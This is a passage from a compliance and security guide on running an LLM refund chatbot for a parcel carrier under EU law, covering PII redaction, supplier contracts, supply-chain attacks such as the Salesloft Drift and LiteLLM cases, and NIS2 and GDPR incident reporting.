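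Sensitive data are harder for some tools to detect. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on invented text in 25 languages. For details such as health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth, recall was 7% for Presidio, 57% for Privacy Filter and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, using a hosted model like Claude as the filter means sending it the data that the filter should hold back. Vats and colleagues caution that invented text may state such details more clearly than real people do.

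Developers' tests of their own tools deserve some suspicion. *Meddies-PII* (2026) reports F1 scores from 0.739 to 0.880 in twelve languages, higher than those of every other tool tested. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) reports a recall of 99.7% on invented English medical text, compared with 88.3% to 97.8% for six other tools. In *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025), the new method also outperformed the others, although its recall across 13 language and country combinations was only 60.5%. The tests differ so much that the carrier cannot predict from any single figure how a detector would do on its own messages.

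The firm can improve a detector by training it on its own text. With 500 labelled examples, Uppala raised a different model's F1 score on support messages to 0.870 in French, 0.886 in German and 0.849 in Spanish. Some of that model's gain over Privacy Filter may come from its more lenient scoring rule.

### What 95% recall leaves behind

*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) describes a recall of about 95% as a practical benchmark for medical text. Suppose the software firm reaches it. At six or seven messages per conversation, the carrier's chatbot handles about 100,000 messages a month. If 20% of them contain one personal detail each, then the number left exposed is

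100,000 × 0.20 × (1 − 0.95) = 1,000

With the 84% recall from the English support messages, it would be about 3,200. Deleting content after 30 days keeps the total near one month's figure, while keeping it for a year would leave twelve times as many details in storage.

The firm can estimate the detector's recall from a sample of its own messages. A thousand messages would contain about 200 details. If the detector finds 190 of them, its true recall is probably between 92% and 98%, so between 400 and 1,600 details would be exposed each month. The misses are also unlikely to be spread evenly across customers. OpenAI warns that its filter can overlook uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so some customers have a much higher risk than average.

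### Pseudonymised logs are usually still personal data

A log that replaces names with pseudonyms is still subject to the GDPR if the organisation can reverse the replacement. The software firm holds the secret key, so it can compute a customer's pseudonym and find all her entries. Deleting the key may not take the log outside the GDPR, because the sample entry includes the order number 60977, and the carrier's order system shows who placed that order.

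Whether a log counts as personal data can depend on which company holds it. The leading case concerns the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority that winds up failing banks. It sent comments from Banco Popular shareholders to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* explains that, under the Court of Justice's judgment of 4 September 2025, such data may not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying the people it describes.

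A company that stores the chatbot's logs without the secret key might benefit from this, but only if the text doesn't identify people. With 1,000 missed details a month, it probably does identify them. The logs are still personal data for the carrier, which must protect them and tell customers who receives their data.

The rules on anonymised and pseudonymised data may change. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026 and invited comments until 30 October, according to Covington's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). In the Digital Omnibus negotiations, the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the rules change, the carrier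 should apply its retention periods and access rules to pseudonymised logs as well.

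## What must the organisation require of its suppliers?

Redaction and access rules protect the data on the software firm's own systems, but several other companies hold the carrier's data or the keys to it. The software firm and the carrier should first list these suppliers and the access each one has, because they can't cut off access they don't know about.

| Supplier | Whose direct supplier | What it holds or controls | What could go wrong |
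|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Carrier | Conversations, credentials for the order system | An intruder reads the orders of every client |
| Payment company | Carrier | Payment records, the ability to pay refunds | Refunds fail or go astray |
| Maker of the order system | Carrier | The software that checks who owns an order | A flaw lets customers see each other's orders |
| Model provider | Software firm | The text of every model call | It leaks conversations or goes offline |
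| Cloud host | Software firm | Servers, databases, the secrets manager | An outage stops the chatbot |
| Gateway software | Software firm, if it has a contract | Runs with the provider keys in memory | A malicious update steals the keys |
| Analytics service | Whichever company installs it | Visitors' behaviour, sometimes names and email addresses | Criminals use the data for phishing |

Under the Implementing Regulation, the software firm must keep a register of its direct suppliers, listing each one's contact point, products and services. It is good practice to also record which credentials each supplier holds and who can cancel them at night.

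### What NIS2 requires

The supply chain duty is in Article 21(2)(d) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2. Under Article 21(3), the organisation must consider each direct supplier's particular weaknesses, the quality of its products and its security practices, including how it develops software. DLA Piper warns in *NIS2 directive explained* (2025) that this can mean renegotiating contracts or even replacing suppliers whose security falls short.

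The legal scholar Van 't Schip calls these provisions a missed opportunity and says they are based on a limited understanding of how supply chains work in practice. He writes mainly about connected devices, but the criticism also applies to the chatbot, because the model provider is not one of the carrier's direct suppliers.

The annex to the European Commission's Implementing Regulation is more specific. Providers bound by the regulation must choose suppliers by written criteria, including the supplier's security practices and the buyer's ability to avoid depending on a single source. Point 5.1.4 lists what their supplier contracts must specify "where appropriate". The software firm probably has to follow this list with its own suppliers, and the carrier can use it as a checklist for its contract with the firm.

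| What the contract should specify | Possible wording for the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | A separate credential for each client, and multi-factor authentication for administrators |
| Staff skills, training and, where appropriate, certificates | Yearly training for everyone who can change the refund function |
| Background checks on staff | Checks on the people who can read conversations |
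| Notice of incidents without undue delay | A phone call within 24 hours, naming the credentials that may be affected |
| A right to audit or to receive audit reports | A yearly report from an independent tester |
| Handling of vulnerabilities | A fix or a temporary block for serious flaws within three days |
| Rules for subcontractors | A list that names the model provider, and 30 days' notice of changes |
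| Duties when the contract ends | Return of the carrier's data, deletion of copies, cancellation of credentials |

The deadlines in the second column are suggestions. A very short notice deadline can backfire if the supplier doesn't count an incident as discovered until it is certain. The contract should therefore count the time from when the supplier reasonably suspects an incident, and allow an incomplete first report. The software firm should also avoid promising to tell the carrier about a model provider's breach within 24 hours of the breach itself, because it can pass on only what the provider has told it.

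Article 28 of the GDPR separately requires a contract between the carrier and the software firm, because the firm is the carrier's processor. One contract can satisfy both laws, but a clause limited to personal data would not cover a stolen provider key or a week-long chatbot outage.

After the contract is signed, the annex still requires the firm to monitor its suppliers' security practices at planned intervals and review them after significant incidents. Replacing the model behind the chatbot is also a good time for a review, even when the provider stays the same.

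### When the model provider offers only standard terms

A firm that spends USD 60 a day is unlikely to persuade a large model provider to rewrite its contract, but the annex allows audit reports in place of a right to audit. The European Commission also lists European cybersecurity certificates as one way to get assurance about a product. If a clause is not feasible, the firm can record why and protect itself by other means.

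It should still read the terms before it sends any customer data. The answers may depend on the product and the account settings, so the firm needs the document that governs its own account, with the date of that version. Five questions matter most for the chatbot:

| Question for the provider's terms | Why it matters | What the firm can do by itself |
|---|---|---|
| How long does the provider keep prompts and replies? | The carrier's 30-day limit doesn't delete the provider's copy | Leave out addresses and other details the model doesn't need |
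| May it train models on them? | The provider would then be using the data for its own purposes | Choose a service or setting that rules this out |
| Where does it process and store them? | Data may leave the EU | Choose a European region, if the contract guarantees one |
| How soon does it report a breach, and to whom? | An email to a former employee helps nobody | Register a shared address that staff read every day |
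| Who pays for calls made with a stolen key? | The bill can exceed the firm's profit | Set a hard cap on the account |

Who pays for a thief's usage matters less if the monthly cap of USD 4,000 described earlier works, because a thief could then cost the firm about that much even if the contract made it pay for everything. But the firm cannot see what the provider does with text it has received, so no technical control can replace a good answer on whether the provider trains on that text. If the terms are unclear about training, the firm should get a written answer or use another provider.

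The firm may also be able to use a model through its cloud host, as Amazon's customers can through Bedrock. It would then have to compare the host's terms with the model provider's, including what they say about which company receives the text.

### Salesloft Drift: stolen access tokens

Good contract terms would have done little for the victims of the best-documented theft from a chatbot supplier. Many firms put Drift, a chatbot from Salesloft, on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. According to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to other services. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that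 the thieves used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The first warnings understated the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) notes that Salesloft's notice of 20 August asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised. The stolen tokens included some for Slack, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI, and these would have kept working if a customer had cancelled only the Salesforce token.

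Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline of the theft. The thief entered Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft told Cloudflare on 23 August. Once the text had been copied, faster notice could only have limited what the thief did next. Cloudflare found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen text, because customers had pasted them into support requests, and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

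Cloudflare has since begun replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The thief had access for about four and a half days before the mass export, so a weekly replacement at a random time would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling within that period. However, a faster thief would have needed only minutes.

Restricting access to approved network addresses is the control with the best evidence behind it. *The Salesloft incident*, by the identity company Okta, describes how someone tried to use a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because the account accepted connections only from approved addresses. Okta is reporting its own success, but the mechanism is simple enough to trust. Few companies do the same, according to CyberScoop, because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier in the chain. The effort seems worthwhile, since Okta's *First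 Drift, now Gainsight* reports another theft of this kind from late October 2025, through a different supplier.

The carrier has little work to do because it has one chatbot supplier, which uses only a few server addresses. The carrier's order system can reject the supplier's credential when it comes from any other address. The contract should require the supplier to announce new addresses in advance, or the chatbot will stop working when it moves to another server. An intruder on the supplier's own servers could still use the credential, so it also needs narrow permissions.

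### Mixpanel: data in an analytics service

The second case involved no stolen credentials. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure activity on the website where API customers manage their accounts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that Mixpanel discovered an intruder on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November, 16 days later. The data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but did not include conversations, passwords or API keys.

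OpenAI dropped Mixpanel and began wider reviews of its suppliers. In December it clarified that the incident had also affected some ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's customers could hardly have prevented this. If the software firm had been among those affected, the main danger would have been a convincing email to its administrator, with the right name and account number, asking for an API key. Even an administrator who signs in with a passkey could paste a key into a reply, so staff need a rule against sending keys by email. OpenAI never asks for keys that way.

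The carrier and the software firm can avoid the same mistake on their own websites. To count how many people abandon a refund claim, an analytics service needs a random visitor number and the page name, but no email address. Withholding unneeded data is more reliable than a clause requiring the supplier to keep it safe, because the supplier can't leak data it never received.

### Malicious releases of LiteLLM

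A supplier's update can also carry malicious code. LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, published malicious versions twice in 2026, and a firm that downloads the free edition may have no contract that lets it complain.

Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* traces the first attack to Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM's build system downloaded without pinning it to a specific version. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and it sent them the secret that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. On 24 March the attackers published versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, which collected cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the exposure at about 40 minutes, but Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* puts it at two hours or more.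 Markovic's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked an archive stolen in that attack to 2,488 corporate domains.

The second attack started with a key that someone forgot to cancel. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, gives LiteLLM's own account:

1. On 27 May an employee published a file that contained the master key to an internal system for running AI agents. Staff noticed quickly, removed the file and marked its keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
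2. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and took a GitHub token belonging to the owner of all LiteLLM's code. The system needed only the right to propose changes.
3. The attacker used this token to steal those of two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker pointed the release system at a malicious copy of the code, started a release with one stolen identity and approved it with another.

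Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes faster. Wang adds that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway, so the broad token was the more serious mistake.

The compromised release, LiteLLM version 1.107.0, ran its malicious code whenever Python started on the machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could run. By 26 October no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach, so the damage remains uncertain.

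Model providers are exposed to the same kind of attack. OpenAI reports that a malicious package from the TanStack project affected the keys the company uses to sign its apps. After a similar incident involving the Axios package, OpenAI replaced the signing material for its macOS apps. Neither incident affected customers' API keys.

### Fixed versions and a list of components

Pinning means telling the build system to install one exact version of each package, including dependencies. Without it, a routine rebuild installs the newest versions. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was safe because it pinned its packages, while people who installed LiteLLM directly without specifying a version could get the malicious version.

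In October the official image was malicious too. Markovic reports that the labels "latest" and "main-stable" delivered it for more than two and a half hours. Such labels move to a new image with each release, so the software firm should identify an image by its hash, which always refers to the same image. A signature would have been weaker protection, because the malicious version came out of LiteLLM's own release system.

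Reading the public source code would not have revealed the malicious files either. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2144 (PYSEC-2026-2)* (2026), a vulnerability database record, reports that they were added only during the build or upload. The record also includes an automated review by Amazon that found nothing harmful in version 1.107.0, so one clean scan is not enough to approve a release.

Waiting three days before installing ordinary updates takes little effort, and a firm that did so would have avoided all three malicious versions, which disappeared within hours. The delay only helps if somebody else finds the problem first, but security companies scan new packages continuously.

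The drawback is that urgent fixes arrive late. LiteLLM (2026) warned on 27 October that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users have updated, and announced a private registry that will supply fixes for the most severe flaws early. The firm therefore needs to wait three days before installing ordinary updates, but install a fix for a serious flaw the same day, after a quick test on a machine without real keys. The annex to the Implementing Regulation also requires security updates to be applied within a reasonable time, tested before installation, and checked to confirm that they come from a trusted source.

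Besides pinning versions to keep out unexpected releases, the firm needs a component list to check whether one has already been installed. The annex requires the firm to obtain information about the components in critical products it buys, and the firm can keep a similar list for its own software. LiteLLM warned in March that its package could be installed unnoticed as part of an agent framework or an MCP server. The list should cover developers' laptops and build tools as well as the chatbot, since Trivy was never part of the finished product. It should also record dates, because a version that ran for one hour in October may since have been removed while the keys stolen through it still work.

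When the next malicious release appears, the carrier can ask whether the firm installed it and expect an answer the same day. If the firm did, it has to remove the package and replace every credential that the machine could reach. Limits on the gateway's outgoing connections would also have helped.

### A second model provider

A dependable provider can still go offline, withdraw a model or change its terms. Under the annex, the firm must consider its ability to use other sources when it chooses suppliers, provide at least partial redundancy according to its risks, and test its continuity plans. The annex doesn't specifically require a second model provider.

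The code for switching is the easy part, especially with a gateway. The second model may interpret the same system prompt differently, write tool calls in another way or follow hidden instructions more readily. Suppose the firm runs 200 test conversations a month through it. At 12 cents each this costs USD 24, plus the time to read the results. If none of them produces a wrong refund request, the true rate is probably below

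3 / 200 = 1.5%

At 500 conversations a day, that could still mean seven or eight wrong requests daily, so the refund service must apply the same checks whichever model is in use. The test conversations should be either invented or real ones without personal data.

The second provider also needs its own contract, key and spending cap, and the carrier has to agree to its use before it receives any customer data. It is better to switch after several minutes of failed calls, because switching automatically after every brief error would spread the same conversations across two companies for little benefit. It is also better to let a person decide when to switch back.

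Once or twice a year, the firm should block the main provider on a quiet morning and time how long the chatbot takes to recover. This test can reveal an expired key or an empty prepaid balance, which a written plan would not. The test should also cover the gateway, because a fault there would cut off both providers.

Many small firms could reasonably decide against all this. If the carrier can do without the chatbot for a day, a page with a parcel-tracking link and a phone number is a cheaper backup, and it avoids sending the conversations to a second company.

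## When must an incident be reported, and to whom?

If a supplier fails or someone steals a key, the software firm and the carrier may have to tell an authority within a day. They may have to report the same event separately, because each answers to its own authority and applies its own test for reporting.

NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of the services that a network or information system provides. The definition covers accidents as well as attacks, so a faulty update that takes the chatbot offline is an incident. An event that could have done such harm but didn't, such as a malicious package that the firm's build system rejected, is a "near miss".

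Under the NIS2 Directive, organisations only have to report significant incidents. Article 23(3) (EUR-Lex) defines an incident as significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable material or non-material damage to others. The directive sets no numerical thresholds for disruption, loss or damage.

### From early warning to final report

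Article 23(1) of the European Parliament and Council's directive sends reports to the country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, where applicable, to the cybersecurity authority. The organisation sends three:

1. **An early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident.** It indicates whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
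2. **A notification within 72 hours of becoming aware.** It gives a first assessment of the severity and impact, and any technical traces of an attacker.
3. **A final report within one month of sending the notification.** It describes the incident, its likely cause, the countermeasures and any effects in other countries.

If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The CSIRT or authority can also ask for an update before the final report.

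The reporting period starts when an organisation becomes "aware" of a significant incident. The European Commission explains in the Implementing Regulation that this happens once an initial assessment has given the organisation a reasonable degree of certainty that the incident has occurred. An alarm alone is therefore not enough. But the organisation must make the assessment in good time, so it can't leave a weekend alarm until Monday to delay the deadline.

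Under the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, an early warning needs only enough information to alert the CSIRT and let the organisation seek help, and reporting should not take staff away from handling the incident. ILR, Luxembourg's regulator, accepts an early warning before anyone knows the impact, even if the incident may turn out not to be significant. The CSIRT should reply within 24 hours where possible, with advice if the organisation asks for it.

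The software firm must also tell its clients, where appropriate, about a significant incident that is likely to affect their service. Under Article 30, any organisation, including one outside NIS2, can voluntarily report a significant incident or a near miss.

### The thresholds for each company

Assuming that its chatbot is a cloud computing service, the software firm must report an incident that meets any one of the fixed criteria in the Implementing Regulation. The carrier must apply the general test in Article 23 and any guidance from its own country. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *NIS2 Notification Guide* (2025) provides figures, so the last column assumes that the carrier is Belgian.

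| Event | Software firm | Carrier, if Belgian |
|---|---|---|
| Direct financial loss | Above EUR 500,000 or 5% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower. For this firm, EUR 400,000 | Above EUR 250,000 or 5% of turnover, whichever is lower. For this carrier, EUR 250,000 |
| Complete outage | More than 30 minutes | At least 20% of users without the service for at least an hour |
| Partial outage | More than an hour for over 5% of EU users, or over 1 million if that is fewer | Deliveries later than the contract guarantees |
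| Data compromised, malice suspected | Any amount of data related to the service | If severe disruption is likely, for example because someone gained wider access than expected |
| Data compromised by accident | Over 5% of EU users affected, or over 1 million if that is fewer | No figure, but considerable damage to others counts |

The software firm must also report any incident that could expose its trade secrets, kill someone or seriously damage someone's health, and any malicious access that could severely disrupt its operations. The Commission describes its criteria as exhaustive, but the Belgian guide says its examples are not, so a Belgian carrier whose incident falls below every figure in the table must still consider the general test.

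Direct loss includes the stolen amount, overtime, investigators, lawyers, compensation and lost revenue, but not fines or insurance premiums. A bill of EUR 380,000 plus EUR 25,000 for the investigation would therefore exceed the software firm's threshold.

Under Article 4 of the Implementing Regulation, smaller incidents count as one significant incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together exceed the financial threshold. Suppose a faulty update makes another client's chatbot pay some refunds twice, and the contract obliges the software firm to reimburse EUR 220,000. If the same fault returns four months later and costs EUR 190,000, the total is EUR 410,000 and the firm has to report. Two short outages with the same cause would not be combined unless their total cost exceeded the financial threshold.

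### A stolen key and a bill of EUR 450,000

Suppose a thief starts using the software firm's provider key early one Saturday and runs up charges about as fast as in the worst theft described earlier.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 9 January 2027, 02:00 | The thief makes the first call |
| Saturday, 06:00 | An engineer answers an alarm and cancels the key. The bill is EUR 450,000 |
| Saturday, 08:00 | The firm has compared the provider's usage records with its own log and is reasonably certain of the theft |
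| Sunday 10 January, 08:00 | Latest time for the early warning |
| Tuesday 12 January, 08:00 | Latest time for the notification |
| Friday 12 February | Latest date for the final report, if the notification went out on 12 January |

These deadlines are maximums. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium accepts waiting until the end of a deadline only in special, justified circumstances, and does not accept an internal approval procedure as a reason for unreasonable delay.

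The loss is EUR 50,000 above the software firm's threshold. If the model provider cancelled the bill a month later, the firm would still have been right to report, because the criterion includes incidents *capable* of causing such a loss. For the same reason, a firm that stopped the thief after an hour, with a loss of EUR 112,500, would have to consider how much the key could have cost. If the provider had enforced a hard cap of USD 4,000, model charges alone could not have come near EUR 400,000.

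The carrier doesn't pay this bill, so it probably has nothing to report if the key gave no access to conversations or orders and the chatbot kept working. If the carrier had held the account itself, the loss would have been only 0.75% of its turnover but well above the EUR 250,000 threshold in Belgium's guidance. In a country without such guidance, the carrier would have to decide for itself whether the loss was significant.

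### Is an unauthorised bill an incident at all?

The software firm's lawyer could argue that there is nothing to report. The thief called the model provider directly and never entered the firm's servers. No customer data leaked, and the chatbot kept working. The financial threshold only determines whether an incident is significant, so the size of the loss is irrelevant if there was no incident.

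The stolen key is data. Article 6 of NIS2 treats data that a system stores for its own operation or protection as part of that system, and that includes a provider key on the firm's server. The key stopped being confidential when the thief obtained it. The calls also weren't authentic, because the thief made them and the provider accepted them as the firm's own.

The reply is more convincing, at least for a key taken from the firm's systems. But if a provider key is "data related to the provision of a cloud computing service", then any malicious theft of one is significant under Article 7 of the Implementing Regulation, even if the thief spends only EUR 90. CSIRTs are unlikely to want a report of every such theft. The text doesn't settle whether the phrase covers provider keys, and an authority might read it more narrowly.

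A theft that causes financial loss can be a significant incident even if the chatbot keeps running. Article 23(1) covers incidents with a significant impact on the provision of services, but it refers to the test in Article 23(3), where financial loss is enough. Belgian law treats the impact on services as a separate condition, which such a theft might not meet. However, the Belgian guide accepts that the Implementing Regulation prevails for the providers it binds, and under that regulation an incident is significant once it meets a single criterion.

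The lawyer's argument is much stronger when nobody stole anything. If a bug trapped one of the firm's own agents in a loop that spent EUR 450,000, that would probably not be an incident, because the key would still be secret, the calls genuine and the chatbot available.

For the stolen key, the firm should send the early warning. Under Article 23, notifying doesn't by itself increase the firm's liability, although the facts it reports could prompt an inspection. An authority can fine the firm for failing to report a significant incident. For a theft of EUR 90, the firm could reasonably record why it considers the incident insignificant, or report it voluntarily.

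### A chatbot that reveals other customers' orders

On Wednesday 20 January at 10:00, a customer sends the carrier a screenshot of a chat that shows a stranger's address. By 14:00, the two companies have learned from the logs that someone used a script overnight to obtain the names, addresses and orders of 1,200 people.

This is a personal data breach under the GDPR as well as an incident under NIS2. Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller, here the carrier, to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The carrier can supply details in stages, and must explain any delay beyond 72 hours. A processor, here the software firm, must tell the controller without undue delay but has no duty under Article 33 to notify the authority. The carrier's 72 hours would normally start when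 the software firm told it about the breach.

Article 34 of the GDPR requires the carrier to tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A list of addresses and parcel contents could help burglars, fraudsters or a violent former partner, so the carrier should write to all 1,200.

| Who reports | To whom | Latest time |
|---|---|---|
| Software firm | Its CSIRT, early warning | Thursday, 14:00 |
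| Software firm | Its CSIRT, notification | Saturday, 14:00 |
| Carrier | Data protection authority | Saturday, 14:00 |
| Carrier | The 1,200 customers | Without undue delay |

The software firm has to report under NIS2, however many people are affected, because it suspects malice. A Belgian carrier should probably also report under NIS2, on the same timetable, because someone gained wider access than expected to information that supports its deliveries. Elsewhere, the carrier would have to judge whether the leak could cause its customers considerable damage.

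The result is different if a customer accidentally mistypes an order number and sees a stranger's address. If the firm's chatbots have 200,000 users in the EU, counting both its clients and their customers, an accidental leak is significant under the Implementing Regulation only if it affects more than 10,000 people. Under the GDPR, the carrier may not need to notify anyone, but it must still record the breach, its effects and what it did about it. Even a single disclosure can be a high risk, though, if the address belongs to someone hiding from a stalker.

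### A day without the model provider

At 08:00 on Monday 1 February, the model provider goes offline, and the chatbot stops answering for all the software firm's clients. Nobody has attacked either company and no data have leaked.

The software firm's outage becomes a significant incident just after 08:30, when its service has been completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The Implementing Regulation makes no exception for outages caused by a supplier. If the firm notices at once, its early warning is due by about 08:30 on Tuesday and its notification by about 08:30 on Thursday. The firm has to report even if the provider's service returns at 08:00 on Tuesday. The model provider may also have to report the outage, but its report would not replace the firm's.

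Switching to a second model provider within 20 minutes would avoid the duty to report, but offering a reduced service might not. If the chatbot can still answer common questions from a fixed list but can't look up orders, its availability is limited, and the firm has to report once this has affected more than 5% of its users for more than an hour. The Commission gives the loss of a chat function as an example of something that can limit a service.

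The same rule applies when a thief uses up the firm's spending cap and the chatbot goes offline. The exemption for scheduled maintenance is unlikely to cover such an outage.

For the carrier, the relevant service is delivering parcels. As long as vans are running and customers can track parcels on the website, a chatbot outage is unlikely to be a severe disruption. The Belgian guide exempts incidents in isolated systems that have no connection with the regulated service. The assessment would change if the chatbot were the only way to book a collection, or if its failure made deliveries later than the contract allows.

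### Deadlines under other laws

Some organisations have to report under other laws too, depending on what they sell.

| Law | Who reports | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Banks, payment institutions and other financial entities, to their supervisor | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and 24 hours of becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report, then a final report within a month |
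| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software or devices, to a CSIRT and ENISA | Within 24 hours | Within 72 hours, then a final report |
| AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems, to the market surveillance authority | Normally within 15 days | As the investigation requires |

In the example, only the carrier's payment company reports under DORA. If the software firm sold its chatbot to a bank, it would need to tell the bank about an incident within an hour or two, because the bank must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as such.

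Under the Cyber Resilience Act, makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, even for products that were already on the market. If attackers used a flaw in the carrier's parcel-tracking app to steal customers' access tokens, the carrier, as the app's maker, would have to report it. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for an incident. The earlier cases would probably not trigger these duties, because they don't involve an app.

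The AI Act uses a narrower category, the "serious incident", which covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. Reports are due within ten days of a death and within two days of the most serious disruption to infrastructure. None of this applies to the refund chatbot. Once the postponed high-risk rules take effect, the carrier would have to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident if it used a high-risk system to assign routes to drivers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

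### What the Digital Omnibus would change

One attack can require several reports. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* lists NIS2, the GDPR, DORA, the Cyber Resilience Act and several sector laws, and notes that their information requirements, timelines and templates are similar but not identical.

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for these reports, a principle that the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises as "report once, share many". According to Alston & Bird, ENISA would run the platform, and organisations would use harmonised templates instead of reporting through separate national channels.

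On 21 October 2026 the Council agreed on a different plan. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the Council wants one entry point in each Member State and an information point at EU level. Denmark already has a single national reporting platform and said, in comments published by the Council of the EU, that it had benefited greatly from it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital omnibus)* (2026) describes SERIMA, a platform that Luxembourg plans to use for both NIS2 and GDPR reports.

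National entry points would help a carrier that must send NIS2 and GDPR reports in one country. They would help less when the software firm must report in another country, because the two companies would still use different portals. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), which represents the technology industry, wants a single entry point that also covers the AI Act, with one template and better-aligned deadlines. Aligning the deadlines is a good idea, since a shared form saves little time if each law still has its own reporting threshold and deadline.

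The reform would also change the GDPR's breach notification rules. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the Council's October position includes the 96-hour deadline. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) expects the extra day to make very little difference for most companies, because first reports will still contain few details. In the case of the 1,200 customers, the extension would move the carrier's GDPR deadline from Saturday to Sunday, but the NIS2 notification would still be due on Saturday.

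The higher threshold would matter more. In a June draft, the Council of the EU (2026) supported it while keeping the duty to document every breach. The carrier would then have to notify the authority about a mistyped order number only if the disclosure created a high risk, as it could for the person hiding from a stalker, but it would probably still have to report the script.

None of these changes is law. The Council can't begin negotiations until Parliament has its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, published by the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise on 7 December 2026, reports that Parliament paused its talks after a split within the EPP, its largest political group. They had not resumed by that date, so the carrier should plan on the current 72-hour deadline and risk threshold.

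## How do the controls map onto NIS2?

Article 21 of NIS2 sets the standard for a company's security precautions, which an authority may ask about after receiving an incident report. The article applies to waterworks and power grids as well as chatbots, so it names few of the controls an LLM application needs. Some of these controls appear almost word for word in the EU's detailed rules, some follow only from a general duty, and others have no basis in NIS2.

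### The ten measures

Article 21(2) of NIS2 lists ten measures that every essential and important entity must take. The annex to the Implementing Regulation describes them in detail, and it probably binds the software firm but not the carrier.

| Letter | Measure | Annex points | Example for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Policies on risk analysis and information system security | 1, 2 | An assessment of what a stolen provider key could cost |
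| (b) | Incident handling | 3 | Instructions for cancelling a key at night |
| (c) | Business continuity, such as backups, disaster recovery and crisis management | 4, 13.1 | A tracking page that works when the chatbot is offline |
| (d) | Supply chain security | 5 | A contract clause on reporting breaches |
| (e) | Security in buying, developing and maintaining systems | 6, 13.2 | A test of each new function before it goes live |
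| (f) | Procedures for assessing whether the measures work | 7 | A fake bad claim in the refund queue |
| (g) | Basic cyber hygiene and training | 8 | A lesson on never sending keys by email |
| (h) | Policies on cryptography and, where appropriate, encryption | 9 | Encryption of stored conversations |
| (i) | Human resources security, access control and asset management | 10, 11, 12, 13.3 | A short list of people who can raise the refund limit |
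| (j) | Multi-factor or continuous authentication and secured communications, where appropriate | 11 | Passkeys for administrators |

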